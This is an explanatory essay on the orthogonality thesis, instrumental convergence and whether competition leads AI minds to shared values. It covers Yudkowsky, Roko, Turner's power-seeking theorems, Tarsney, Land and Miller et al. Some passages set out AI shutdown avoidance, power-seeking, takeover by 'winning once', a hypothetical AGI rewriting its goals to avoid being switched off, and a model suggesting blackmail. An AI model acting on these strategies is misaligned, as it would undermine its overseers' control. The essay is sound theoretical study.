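Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly plan for, there is a possible agent that pursues it intelligently. The strong form is that such an agent also needs no complications or defects beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

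Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, are impossible no matter how much anyone is paid. But humans could plan paperclip production very well if the alien paid them. The strong form implies that a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well. The strong form would be false if, for example, such a mind needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it worse at planning.

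The strong form does not mean that every design can take every goal. Yudkowsky says it would not be easy to adapt a computable version of AIXI, which pursues only sensory rewards, to care about making large diamonds in the outside world. An engineer who wanted diamonds might need a different design. The strong form also does not imply that training can reliably produce a chosen goal, because that depends on the training methods.

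Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a significant probability that only some feasible goals would remain stable in a powerful AI that can reflect on itself. Yudkowsky is not certain he is quoting Christiano correctly. One possible reason is that a system retraining parts of itself could check only goals that depend directly on its sense data. If only some goals are stable, the strong form is false, but the unstable goals might include those friendly to humans.

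### Judging a new goal by the old one

People who doubt that an intelligent agent would exchange a strange goal for a better one usually argue that it would judge the exchange by what it wants now. Yudkowsky gives the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he does not want murders and expects the pill to lead to them.

Suppose the paperclip agent has the machine for 100 days and will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal. On the first morning, somebody offers to change it so that it values only diamonds. It would then make 300 diamonds and no paperclips. The agent judges the offer by how many paperclips would result, so it compares 1,000 with 0 and refuses. It would be glad to have the 300 diamonds after the change, but it doesn't value diamonds when it makes the decision.

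More intelligence would help the agent predict these results, so it would be less likely to accept by accident. But the extra intelligence would not give the agent a reason to value the diamonds.

The agent might accept if the person also offered 1,500 paperclips in return, because changing goals would then produce more paperclips than refusing. Bostrom lists several less artificial exceptions. An agent might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. It might already want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. It might also discard part of a complicated utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. In each case, the agent still uses its present goal to decide whether to change.

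### Why have a fixed goal at all?

Forum readers often ask why a very capable AI would have a fixed goal. People change their minds about what matters, so it seems odd to expect a smarter mind to be more rigid.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational about how to achieve it. In their example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, then stops painting on the second. She never fails to pursue a goal that she still has.

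A critic in a forum discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows she must keep that goal to finish the wall. Southan answered that an agent can foresee the failure and regard it as irrelevant, because it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a goal is. Let V₀ be the agent's utility function today, V_t the one it will have on day t, and s_t the state of the world on that day. The agent could score a plan in either of these ways:

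- Σ V₀(s_t), which judges every day by today's goal.
- Σ V_t(s_t), which judges each day by the goal the agent will have then.

An agent that uses the first formula has a reason to keep its goal. An agent that uses the second would want goals that are easy to satisfy. The paperclip agent, for instance, could raise its score without making more paperclips by altering itself to count each one as a million. Another participant in the discussion found this result strange. Southan says that the paper's argument doesn't depend on any such wish for satisfaction, and that its conclusion is only that AI systems would not be irrational if they changed their goals, not that they will change them.

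Someone who wants the wall to be blue, whatever they want later, does seem to make a mistake by not pressing the button. But an agent could care about a goal only while it has that goal, just as a person may want to finish a crossword but not mind losing interest halfway through. The paper is therefore a fair objection to the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals. It is less of a problem for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because the argument applies equally to kind goals and paperclip goals. It also gives no reason to expect that agents that drop their goals would adopt the same new one.

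### Goals that change with understanding

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that intelligence and values are related, but not so closely that all minds would end up with the same goal as they became more intelligent. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. On a graph, values that were independent of intelligence would be at right angles to it, while values that converged on one goal as intelligence increased would move with it along a diagonal. An oblique line lies between the two.

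One of her reasons is that people and machines express their goals in terms of what they think exists. Suppose a villager's main aim is to protect the spirit of a river, but she studies hydrology and stops believing in the spirit. She might decide to protect the water, the village's ceremonies, or nothing at all. Her original goal does not determine which of these choices would remain faithful to it. A paperclip agent that learned more physics would also have to decide whether a loop of wire a few atoms long is a paperclip.

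Defenders of the strong form can reasonably reply that people working for the alien would have to settle the same question before they could collect their money, so the difficulty comes from the goal and not from wanting it for its own sake. But if the answer to that question depends on how a mind thinks, as Taylor suspects, one can't simply attach a finished goal to a mind and then make the mind smarter.

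She also argues that simple minds cannot have fully consistent preferences, because working them out takes too much computation, while highly intelligent minds have a reason to become more consistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap the drinks in a circle until this person has the original drink back and three pennies fewer. A smart agent would want to avoid this, so some sets of preferences fit badly with high intelligence, which counts against a completely unrestricted thesis. But consistency does not select one goal, since all three agents with the machine have perfectly consistent preferences.

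Taylor's other arguments concern the boundary between beliefs and values. Suppose one farmer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a flood and would count it as a loss of 50. Another thinks the chance is 20 per cent and would count it as a loss of 25. Both expect an average loss of 5, so both buy insurance that costs 4. Someone who saw only these purchases couldn't tell that the farmers disagree about how likely a flood is and how bad it would be. This makes it harder to tell from behaviour alone whether two agents have the same values, but the farmers could still have separate opinions and values.

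Human brains may not clearly separate final goals from instrumental ones either. Taylor observes that people revise what they value by talking and thinking about it, and may change their minds about whether they help others for its own sake or for their own benefit while behaving much as before. If so, a more intelligent version of a person may have no fixed list of final goals to keep.

Together these points seriously challenge the strong form. They are a much smaller problem for the weak form, which requires only that some suitable mind be possible. They also do not show that ideal reasoners would share a goal, since Taylor herself thinks such reasoners could differ in both their starting beliefs and their utility functions. She guesses that the line is only about 3 degrees from the diagonal, which would make intelligence much more important to values than Bostrom's picture suggests. But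 she admits that it is unclear what the number measures, so it is hard to give it much weight.

### Knowledge and values that developed together

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to separating intelligence from values because the two evolved together in animals. A bitter taste is both a bad experience and a warning that the food may be poisonous. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. An animal's values therefore affect what it notices and learns.

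Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs something like this because it can't consider every possibility. He estimates that a chess player with about 30 moves available on each of 60 turns would face 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. Ordinary life offers far more. He thinks an agent with a single goal and no other values to guide its attention would be overwhelmed. This is a version of the frame problem in AI, which is how to work out what is relevant without checking everything.

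If Heylighen is right, the strong form is false, because a mind devoted only to paperclips would be less capable than one with a richer set of values. But chess is an awkward example for him, because chess programs beat the best humans without examining all those sequences. They estimate which positions are promising for one purpose, winning. Heylighen accepts that such shortcuts exist but thinks they do not transfer easily to other subjects. That may limit simple optimisers. Still, a paperclip agent could learn to pay attention to steel prices, electricity and human opposition because they affect how many paperclips it can make, without valuing any of them for their own sake.

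Heylighen makes a separate argument about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn by predicting human writing, so they pick up human values along with human knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably add something like "morally wrong", because people usually write that. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models, and that one of them would never propose using human flesh as raw material for a paperclip factory.

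This is a good reason to expect such models to resemble people more than a mind picked at random would, but it does not show that a model's knowledge guarantees its values. Heylighen describes how a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and says developers need guardrails to prevent this. A system can know that people consider blackmail wrong and still suggest it. His examples also do not refute the weak form, because they concern how people train these models now, and the weak form covers every possible design.

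Heylighen also doesn't expect minds to arrive at one goal. Humans have many conflicting values, and he thinks this makes them adaptable. For example, fear takes over from curiosity when they hear a twig break. He expects a capable AI to need similar variety, and thinks that devotion to a single goal would confine a system to narrow tasks.

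## Shared means: the 2008 proposal of universal instrumental values

The paperclip agent and the diamond agent choose different settings on the machine, but both want the electricity to stay on, and neither wants anyone to sell the machine for scrap. A defender of the argument can build on this by suggesting that even if final goals differ without limit, smart agents would pursue nearly all of them by the same means, and so would share most of a strategy.

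In 2008, Steve Omohundro proposed a version of what researchers call instrumental convergence. He argued that all computation and physical work need space, time, matter and energy, so an agent with more of these can do better at almost any goal. Bostrom later defined a convergent instrumental goal as one that, if achieved, would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations. The usual candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's present goal, and gaining resources, information and intelligence.

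*Instrumental convergence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a visitor to a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor doesn't know what the builders were making, but can be fairly sure that somebody built the structure, because many projects need a good way to move energy and materials. The best cable for a diamond factory is probably also the best cable for a paperclip factory, even though diamonds and paperclips are made of different materials.

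The page compares the real world to "an extremely complicated game". On the first move, the player must choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. Nobody can predict every move of a player much better than themselves, but most people could guess that this player would choose to gather more. This is close to the picture the argument began with, but it doesn't require the players to share a goal.

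### How much the claim covers

The guess is easy because it only picks out a broad class of strategies. The page counts a class as convergent if it seems to contain the best findable strategy for at least 90 per cent of utility functions. "Acquire resources" is a plausible example, but it includes mining asteroids, robbing banks and saving up, so two agents could both acquire resources without sharing a single action. A narrower class, such as mining with pickaxes, is much less likely to qualify because some other method will probably be better.

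A convergent strategy also has to beat the alternatives, which is harder than beating inaction. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. The page applies this test to the more hopeful idea that agents would trade with humans and respect their property. Trade might earn a paperclip maximiser more paperclips than doing nothing, but if seizing everything would earn still more, trade isn't its best strategy. Anyone who hopes that smart agents will converge on decent behaviour therefore has to show that decency serves those agents' goals better than anything else they could do, even when they are far stronger than everyone around them.

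Even the pursuit of resources has exceptions. An agent with a small, finite task and a strong dislike of side effects might take only what the task requires. The page treats such agents as special cases that an engineer would have to build deliberately.

Wanting something as a means also doesn't make it an end. Airline passengers buy tickets to get somewhere, and wouldn't buy one to a place they had no wish to visit. Similarly, someone who loves a particular oak has no reason to cut it down just because the timber would serve most other goals.

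### Roko's proposal

In 2008 a forum contributor who wrote as Roko suggested that people should adopt as final goals whatever nearly all agents would want as means. He called these things universal instrumental values, and creativity was one of his examples.

The proposal might reasonably appeal to someone who wants values that are not peculiar to one species. Human tastes depend on the accidents of human evolution, and another species would have different ones, but energy and knowledge would be useful to almost any mind. Roko thought his approach more objective than the philosopher William Frankena's list of good things, which begins with life, consciousness and activity. If he was right, his proposal would supply the step from shared strategies to shared values that is missing from the argument that smart minds converge.

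Roko wrote on his blog that a very large collection of agents would end up agreeing on the right thing to do. A reader named Carl disagreed, giving the example of one agent that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants power to go to agents like itself, and each might prefer agents to have less power in total if that would help its own cause. Roko answered that he had been ambiguous, and that he meant each agent, considered in isolation, would reach the same view of what to do.

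That is a large concession, because two people who both say "I should have the house" want different things to happen.

### "Invisible Frameworks"

Yudkowsky replied to Roko on 22 August 2008 in "Invisible Frameworks". He first disputed the word "universal", arguing that whatever a button does, some possible mind has a utility function that favors not pressing it. He allowed that if one chose how much weight to give each possible mind, one could probably find buttons that most would press, such as a button that supplied free energy.

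Yudkowsky next objected that Roko's proposal ignores what means are for. A car is useful for getting chocolate, going to dinner parties and even buying more cars, and nearly every intelligent agent needs to travel. By Roko's rule, people should therefore value driving for its own sake and might drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had listed creativity and not driving because creativity already appealed to him. A commenter argued that destroying every agent with different goals also seems useful for most goals, so Roko's rule would appear to make that a final goal too. Another participant replied that this usually takes far too many resources, and that animals rarely wage war on the rest of their own species. The point about resources is fair, but it would no longer apply if destroying other agents became easy.

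Yudkowsky's main argument was that an objective fact about how many agents do something gives agents a reason to change their final goals only if they already care how widespread a goal is. The question "How many agents do this?" has the same answer for everyone once someone has fixed a way of weighting possible minds and sorting their actions. But a paperclip maximiser could learn that most agents find travel useful and still want only paperclips.

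He compared Roko to the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. They reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 × 13, a fact as objective as any about how many agents want energy. Roko would naturally ask the Pebblesorters why it matters whether a heap is prime, but he had not asked himself why it matters whether a goal is universal. He didn't notice the question because it was part of the framework he used to judge values.

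Roko replied that Yudkowsky seemed to require an objectively right theory to persuade every possible mind. No theory could pass that test, because somebody could build a machine that always answers "I disagree". He suggested facts about the world might make some values special in another way, and proposed calling them "objectively canonical" instead of right. He also said he would not use such a new philosophical idea to write the goals of a powerful AI.

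Roko's complaint about the test is reasonable. As another commenter pointed out, a broken calculator doesn't disprove arithmetic. But Roko still needed to explain why being widely useful should make something worth wanting for its own sake. He later accepted that most of the criticism was correct, and wrote that finding universality attractive is itself a preference that someone could reject.

Carl's objection leads to a further problem, which is that the means nearly all agents want would not give them a common end. The paperclip agent wants energy for itself, as a means. If every agent made this a final goal, each would want energy for itself, and their values would still conflict. The goal could instead be impersonal, so that every agent wanted there to be plenty of energy, whoever held it. That would be a shared value, but it would not pass Roko's test, because most agents have no reason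 to want their rivals to have more energy.

### Counting goals at a fork

A small example shows how much agreement about means implies about ends. An agent stands at a fork in a path. The left path leads to end state A, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose B or C. The agent can't turn back and cares only about where it ends up.

Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each state then has a one in three chance of the highest reward. The agent should go left if A is best and right if B or C is best, so going right is best for two thirds of goals.

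If two agents' goals are drawn independently, the chance that they choose the same path is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, but the chance that they want the same end state is only 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. Even when both go right, they take different branches at the junction half the time.

If the right-hand path leads to n end states instead of two, n/(n + 1) of goals favour it, but two agents want the same end state with probability 1/(n + 1).

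| End states on the right | Goals that favour going right | Two agents choose the same path | Two agents want the same end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| 9 | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 98% | 1% |

With nine end states on the right, going right meets the reference page's 90 per cent standard. With 99, nearly all agents go right, but two of them have only a one in a hundred chance of wanting the same end state. Adding end states on the right leads more agents to go right by giving their goals more ways to differ.

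The percentages also depend on what counts as a separate end state. If B and C differ only in a detail that no agent could care about, they are one state, and goals divide evenly between left and right. Yudkowsky's remark about weighting minds and sorting actions matters because any claim that "most goals" favour a strategy depends on a choice about how to count them.

Roko's proposal would also fail at the fork. Going right is useful because it keeps two options open. An agent whose final goal was to keep options open would go right and then wait at the junction as long as it could, because choosing B or C would close an option. An agent that wanted A, B or C would have no reason to wait there.

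### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results of this kind for Markov decision problems, the finite worlds described earlier. Their method does not require independent random rewards. Any three rewards, such as 7, 4 and 2, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. The 7 falls on A in two of these and on B or C in the other four, so going right is best more often.

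The proof works by pairing goals. Whenever an assignment of rewards favours going left, swapping the rewards of A and B gives one that favours going right, so at least as many assignments favour right as favour left. Under suitable conditions on how the paths connect, the same reasoning applies whenever the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they write that something holds for "most" goals.

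They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of goals, of how well an agent could do from that state, not counting the reward for the state itself. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent with one end state can expect a reward of 1/2, and an agent with a choice of two can expect 2/3. These averages depend on how rewards are distributed, whereas the share of goals that favour going right is two thirds for any continuous distribution.

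Their results also cover agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. In Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game for good, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore better for most goals, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score. The researchers conclude that such agents would tend to avoid being shut down for the same reason. But an agent that cares only about its next state has no general reason to choose the path with more options if the rewards for all states are independent draws from the same distribution.

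The theorems apply to optimal strategies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend further, but they acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely play optimally in complex environments. The theorems also give each rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards. In some environments, seeking power is a worse strategy for most goals. Power is an average across goals, so a state that is extremely useful for a few goals can have high power even when other states are better for most.

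### What the critics accept

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* discusses two philosophers who doubt that such results support fears about AI. David Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish what they were meant to, and in particular that they give no strong support to worries about catastrophe. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. He also warns that the claim becomes trivial if power is defined as being able to pursue your goals effectively without giving anything up.

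Tarsney has his own reservations about the theorems, because they assume that an agent adds up rewards over time and they rely on particular features of its surroundings. He therefore uses ordinary decision trees with any utility function over final outcomes, and asks what an agent would choose if its utility function were random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

The answer depends on what "more power" means. If one option lets an agent do everything another allows and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Free information also fits, because an agent can ignore it. If an option improves what the agent can achieve in every direction, almost every random agent will choose it.

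But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then having more options may make no difference. One of Tarsney's examples can be recast as a raffle with three prizes and six tickets. An agent that goes up gets three tickets for the first prize, two for the second and one for the third. An agent that goes down can choose between a 2–3–1 split and a 1–4–1 split. Exactly half of random agents choose each path, even though going down seems to give an agent more power, since it offers the upper split with the first two prizes swapped and another split as well. The third prize always has one ticket, so agents go up if they prefer the first prize to the second and down if they prefer the second.

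Tarsney also proves that no convergent measure of power can rank every pair of options. For example, a school leaver might be choosing between training as a surgeon and training as a pilot. Either choice would mean gaining some abilities and giving up others, so to predict it, an observer would need to know what the person wanted. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would get its favourite, whatever that was.

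The theorems and Tarsney's results support a limited form of convergence in strategy. They don't support convergence in values, because they assume that agents have different final goals and that those goals stay fixed.

### Intelligence as the final goal

The philosopher Nick Land rejects that starting point. He thinks survival, resources and greater intelligence are the only final goals that matter in the long run, and that every final goal nature has produced began as a means that was then exaggerated. This is partly true, since curiosity helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, and people now enjoy learning things that help with neither. The reference page gives the same example, although it treats curiosity as a special result of how humans evolved.

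Land thinks an AI that improves its own intelligence will outcompete one that serves some outside goal, so the motive that lasts will be the pursuit of more intelligence. He does not expect this to be good for humans, but he welcomes it.

Land also changes the story of Gandhi's pill so that the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land thinks that refusing it would mean trusting something more than thought, and that no one can defend this by thinking. But an agent can weigh the risk without giving up its goal. Suppose the paperclip agent would make 1,000 paperclips without the pill. With the pill, it would make 5,000 if its goal survived and none if it did not. It should take the pill if it thinks its goal has more than a one in five chance of surviving. Land could reply that the agent has no good way to estimate that chance.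 Even so, the agent would be guessing which choice would make more paperclips, and it would not have to value intelligence for its own sake.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, develops Land's view and credits him. The author accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not make an agent kind, but disputes the expectation that a mind which keeps improving itself would stay devoted to a simple goal it picked up in training. The author argues that among agents that survive, improve themselves and compete, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open have an advantage.

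Part of the argument is that a simple goal is burdensome to keep. A paperclip agent that came to understand the world in terms of unfamiliar physics would have to keep translating its findings back into terms of paperclips, while a rival that wanted capability itself would not. The post doesn't estimate the size of this burden, and a paperclip agent could put off most of the translation until it had the resources to start making paperclips. The author anticipates this reply and answers that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up over time. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that simple goals fail the test.

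The author also cites human history, in which an inherited urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. This is good evidence that goals can broaden as minds become more capable. But the post's other examples, which include monasteries, rockets and people who ruin their lives over chess, seem to show goals diverging rather than converging.

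One commenter objected that ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might likewise beat a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing to control the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Another commenter observed that thinking uses energy, so selection removes intelligence that isn't worth the energy it uses. In the extreme case, the winners might be self-copying machines just clever enough to spread and consume whatever energy they found. Defenders answered that intelligence also brings in energy, as human success suggests. But if competition preserves only as much intelligence as is worth its energy, intelligence is still a means.

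The post also claims that a mind able to outwit everyone would have to be strangely oblivious to miss that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replied that such a mind could notice this and not care, just as he knew that evolution had produced his own values and still cared about them.

Another objection, which the author calls "the real crux", is that an agent with a simple goal might need to win only once. If it gained complete control before competition could weed it out, it might keep its goal indefinitely. The author replies that the agent would still need to become smarter, because keeping power would remain hard and would require making repairs and foreseeing new threats. That seems likely, but a paperclip agent could do all this to protect its paperclips, without changing its goal.

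Even if Land were right that minds come to value intelligence, they might still want different things. One critic observed that there are endless branches of mathematics and many ways to be intelligent. One mind might want to use a planet's computers to study prime numbers, while another might want to simulate weather. The post lists results that would count against its view, such as narrow-minded agents regularly beating intelligence-seeking ones in complex environments. How far competition narrows the range of values depends on what the agents are competing for.

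### The same resources, different owners

Agreement about means can also make conflict more likely. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents with optimal strategies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power leads an agent to take power from others.

However, wanting the same resource can bring agents into conflict. Suppose each agent now has its own machine, and a power station supplies 100 units of electricity a day. One agent can turn each unit into a paperclip, and the other can turn each unit into a diamond. Both know exactly how electricity works, and both want as much of it as they can get. If they split the supply equally, each gets 50 units, and either can gain another unit only if the other loses one. If the diamond agent's machine ran on gas instead, the agents would have less in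 common, but they would have no reason to fight.

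## Populations under competition: whether selection leaves one set of values

The paperclip agent and the diamond agent both want the power station's electricity. Suppose they can also use it to build copies of themselves, and the number of paperclip agents grows by 3 per cent a year while the number of diamond agents grows by 2 per cent. If the two groups start out equal, after a thousand years paperclip agents will outnumber diamond agents by about 17,000 to one. Nearly all the agents would then agree that paperclips are what matters, although none of them had changed its mind.

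If the winners of a competition share the same values, their agreement is no evidence that they have discovered a truth about values. They may have won for another reason, such as access to cheap steel. Still, if competition reliably favoured one set of values, powerful agents might end up sharing those values for reasons that have little to do with insight.

### Changing a goal to win trust

Agents might also change their goals to avoid losing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It realises that its makers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it could safely do so. So it rewrites its utility function to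 give equal weight to paperclips and to its makers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if it were switched off.

Suppose Alice can help an AI make 10 extra paperclips, but wants a reward that would reduce its total by 3. Once she has helped, the AI does better by keeping the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't help and the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI first changes its utility function to subtract 5 if it breaks a promise, and Alice can see the change. Cheating her would be worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the AI, and rewarding her would be worth 10 − 3 = 7. Alice therefore helps, and the AI ends up 7 paperclips better off by its original utility function. It could not have gained them by privately deciding to be honest, because Alice is responding to the utility function she can see.

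The way other agents treat an agent gives it a reason to change its goal only if it cares about that treatment, the others can at least partly observe its utility function, and it expects the change to be an improvement by its old utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goal.

Miller and his co-authors present this as a counterexample to a strong orthogonality thesis, which they define as the claim that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. Yudkowsky's strong form instead concerns whether a strange goal makes a mind harder to build. Their objection works against the version they define, since a smarter AI would understand bargaining better and might edit itself differently, but it does not affect Bostrom's claim about which agents are possible.

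The best edit also depends on who else is around. Suppose two agents must divide $100, and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing.

Even complete honesty can be a disadvantage. In another of the paper's examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if they can't tell which it is. A defender who cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer from silence that it is weak. If the defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, an honest defender loses 50 on average, while one known to be capable of lying loses 10.

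### Competition at the edge of survival

To get from these edits to a shared utility function, Miller and colleagues imagine an extremely competitive environment with four features:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- Every AI has the same technology.
- The AIs do not agree to limit the competition.

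Let p be the share of an AI's utility function that it devotes to influencing other agents, for example by caring about staying loyal to its allies. The remaining 1 − p goes to everything else it wants, such as paperclips. An agent that devotes 51 per cent of its concern to not betraying its friends is a better ally than one that devotes 50 per cent. The model assumes that a higher p always brings in more resources, so each AI has to exceed its rivals' p, and p rises towards 1.

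A gruesome version of this problem, used in teaching, imagines a wizard who offers to free 70 per cent of a starving city from the need to eat, choosing the people who have injured themselves most. If those who qualified were still much better off than dead, some of the people left out would have injured themselves a little more to take their place. Nearly everyone therefore either accepts death or injures themselves until they are barely better off than dead. Both the residents and the AIs could do much better by agreeing on a limit.

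Even if p approaches 1, the survivors share a utility function only if one function is best for gaining resources, and the paper says only that one might be. One function could be best near a black hole and another in the empty space between galaxies, although the paper suggests that a single master function might specify what to want in each place.

Several other assumptions are also demanding. Killing agents for being slightly worse is much harsher than most competition, and under milder selection nearly equal agents can coexist for a long time. It also seems unlikely that extra concern for allies would always help, since an agent that cared about nothing else might neglect its own power supply. The AIs are also assumed not to cooperate even though they can see one another's goals, but agents that can check each other's goals are well placed to enforce a limit on p. The paper acknowledges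 this, but notes that an AI might secretly lower its concern for paperclips in a way that only one neighbour could see.

An agent's original goal might not disappear completely when it adopts shared values. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They might accept, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser would have voluntarily become an enemy of paperclips in two steps. It could have prevented this by making the first change only on the condition that any later change also be good by its original goal. But potential allies would trust it less if they knew about the condition.

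Even survivors with the same function might not share values. If each valued its own survival, their goals would conflict, as they would under Roko's proposal if each agent valued energy for itself.

### Hawks and doves

According to the paper, it is also possible that no single utility function can take over, because the best one depends on how common the others are. An aggressive agent does well among passive ones, which give way to it, but badly among other aggressive agents, because they waste resources fighting each other.

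This resembles the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes two animals competing for a prize worth V. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other is injured and loses C, and each is equally likely to win. Two doves share the prize.

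With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 6, the average payoffs are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (4 − 6)/2 = −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 4/2 = 2 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is −h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 5h, and a dove's is 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h. The two payoffs are equal when h is 2/3. If only half the population are hawks, hawks average 1.5 and doves average 1, so hawks become more common. If nine in ten are hawks, hawks average −0.5 and doves average 0.2, so doves become more common. Selection therefore pushes the population towards two thirds hawks and one third doves, and preserves both.

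Everyone averages 2/3 at that point, though they would average 2 if they were all doves. An all-dove population would not last, because the first hawk to arrive would get 4 from every encounter.

The earlier selection model used fixed scores, but here the scores change with the makeup of the population. As long as the population adjusts gradually, stronger selection returns it to the two-thirds mixture faster after a disturbance.

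Someone who expects convergence could reply that every animal might follow a single strategy, which is to act as a hawk two thirds of the time. This would indeed be stable. Write P(x | y) for the average payoff of strategy x against strategy y. Maynard Smith called a strategy σ evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of these holds:

- P(σ | σ) > P(μ | σ), so newcomers do worse against the established strategy than it does against itself.
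- P(σ | σ) = P(μ | σ) and P(σ | μ) > P(μ | μ), so newcomers do equally well against the established strategy, but it does better against them than they do against each other.

If σ acts as a hawk two thirds of the time, it meets the second condition. It does better against a dove than another dove does (earning 10/3 rather than 2), and better against a hawk than another hawk does (losing 2/3 rather than 1).

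The same proportion of fights can come from a population of identical animals that randomise or from a mix of two fixed types, hawks and doves, and the game does not determine which. Final goals are more like fixed types, since an agent can't easily switch between loving and hating conflict from one day to the next. If the hawks and doves differ in what they value, competition can preserve both sets of values indefinitely.

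The result also depends on the size of the payoffs. If an injury subtracts only 2, a hawk gets 1 against another hawk, where a dove would get 0, and it still gets 4 against a dove. Hawks then do better than doves against either opponent, so selection leaves only hawks.

### Driving on the left or the right

Competition can lead everyone in a population to behave the same way, with the starting point determining which behaviour they share. Suppose drivers score 1 each time they meet someone who drives on the same side of the road, and 0 otherwise. If a share q of drivers use the left, driving on the left scores q on average and driving on the right scores 1 − q. The side with more than half the drivers scores higher, so the rest switch to it. A population that starts with 51 per cent on the left therefore ends with everyone on the left, and one that starts with 49 per cent on the left ends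 with everyone on the right.

Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and they are equally good. Two islands that never had contact could settle on opposite sides even if all their drivers were perfectly intelligent.

The surviving convention can be the worse one. Suppose two drivers who both use the left get a payoff of 1.1 instead of 1, perhaps because the cars are slightly cheaper to make. Driving on the left is then better for an individual only if more than about 48 per cent of the others do it. If 60 per cent start on the right, the population will settle there, and no driver can gain by changing sides alone. A government can move everyone at once, as Sweden's did in 1967, through coordination rather than selection.

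Values could spread in the same way. In one society, people might trust only those who care about keeping promises, and in another, only those who care about sharing with neighbours. Newcomers to either society would do better by acquiring the value already common there, and each society could go on producing people who sincerely held its value.

### Rivals as a source of variety

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that life on Earth counts against the idea that harsh competition leaves only one kind of winner. Plankton compete intensely for light and food in water that is much the same over huge distances, yet many kinds coexist.

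He gives several reasons. Improving one ability further usually brings smaller and smaller gains. An organism has limited energy, so what it uses for speed is unavailable for armour. Each successful species also creates opportunities for others. For example, if one kind of plankton becomes very common, anything that eats or infects it has plenty of food, and the plankton's advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because how well a type does depends on how common it is, with hawks and doves as a simple case.

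Millidge acknowledges that plankton presumably have no values, so they are direct evidence about variety in ways of living but only indirect evidence about variety in goals. But they show that strong competition doesn't automatically produce uniformity.

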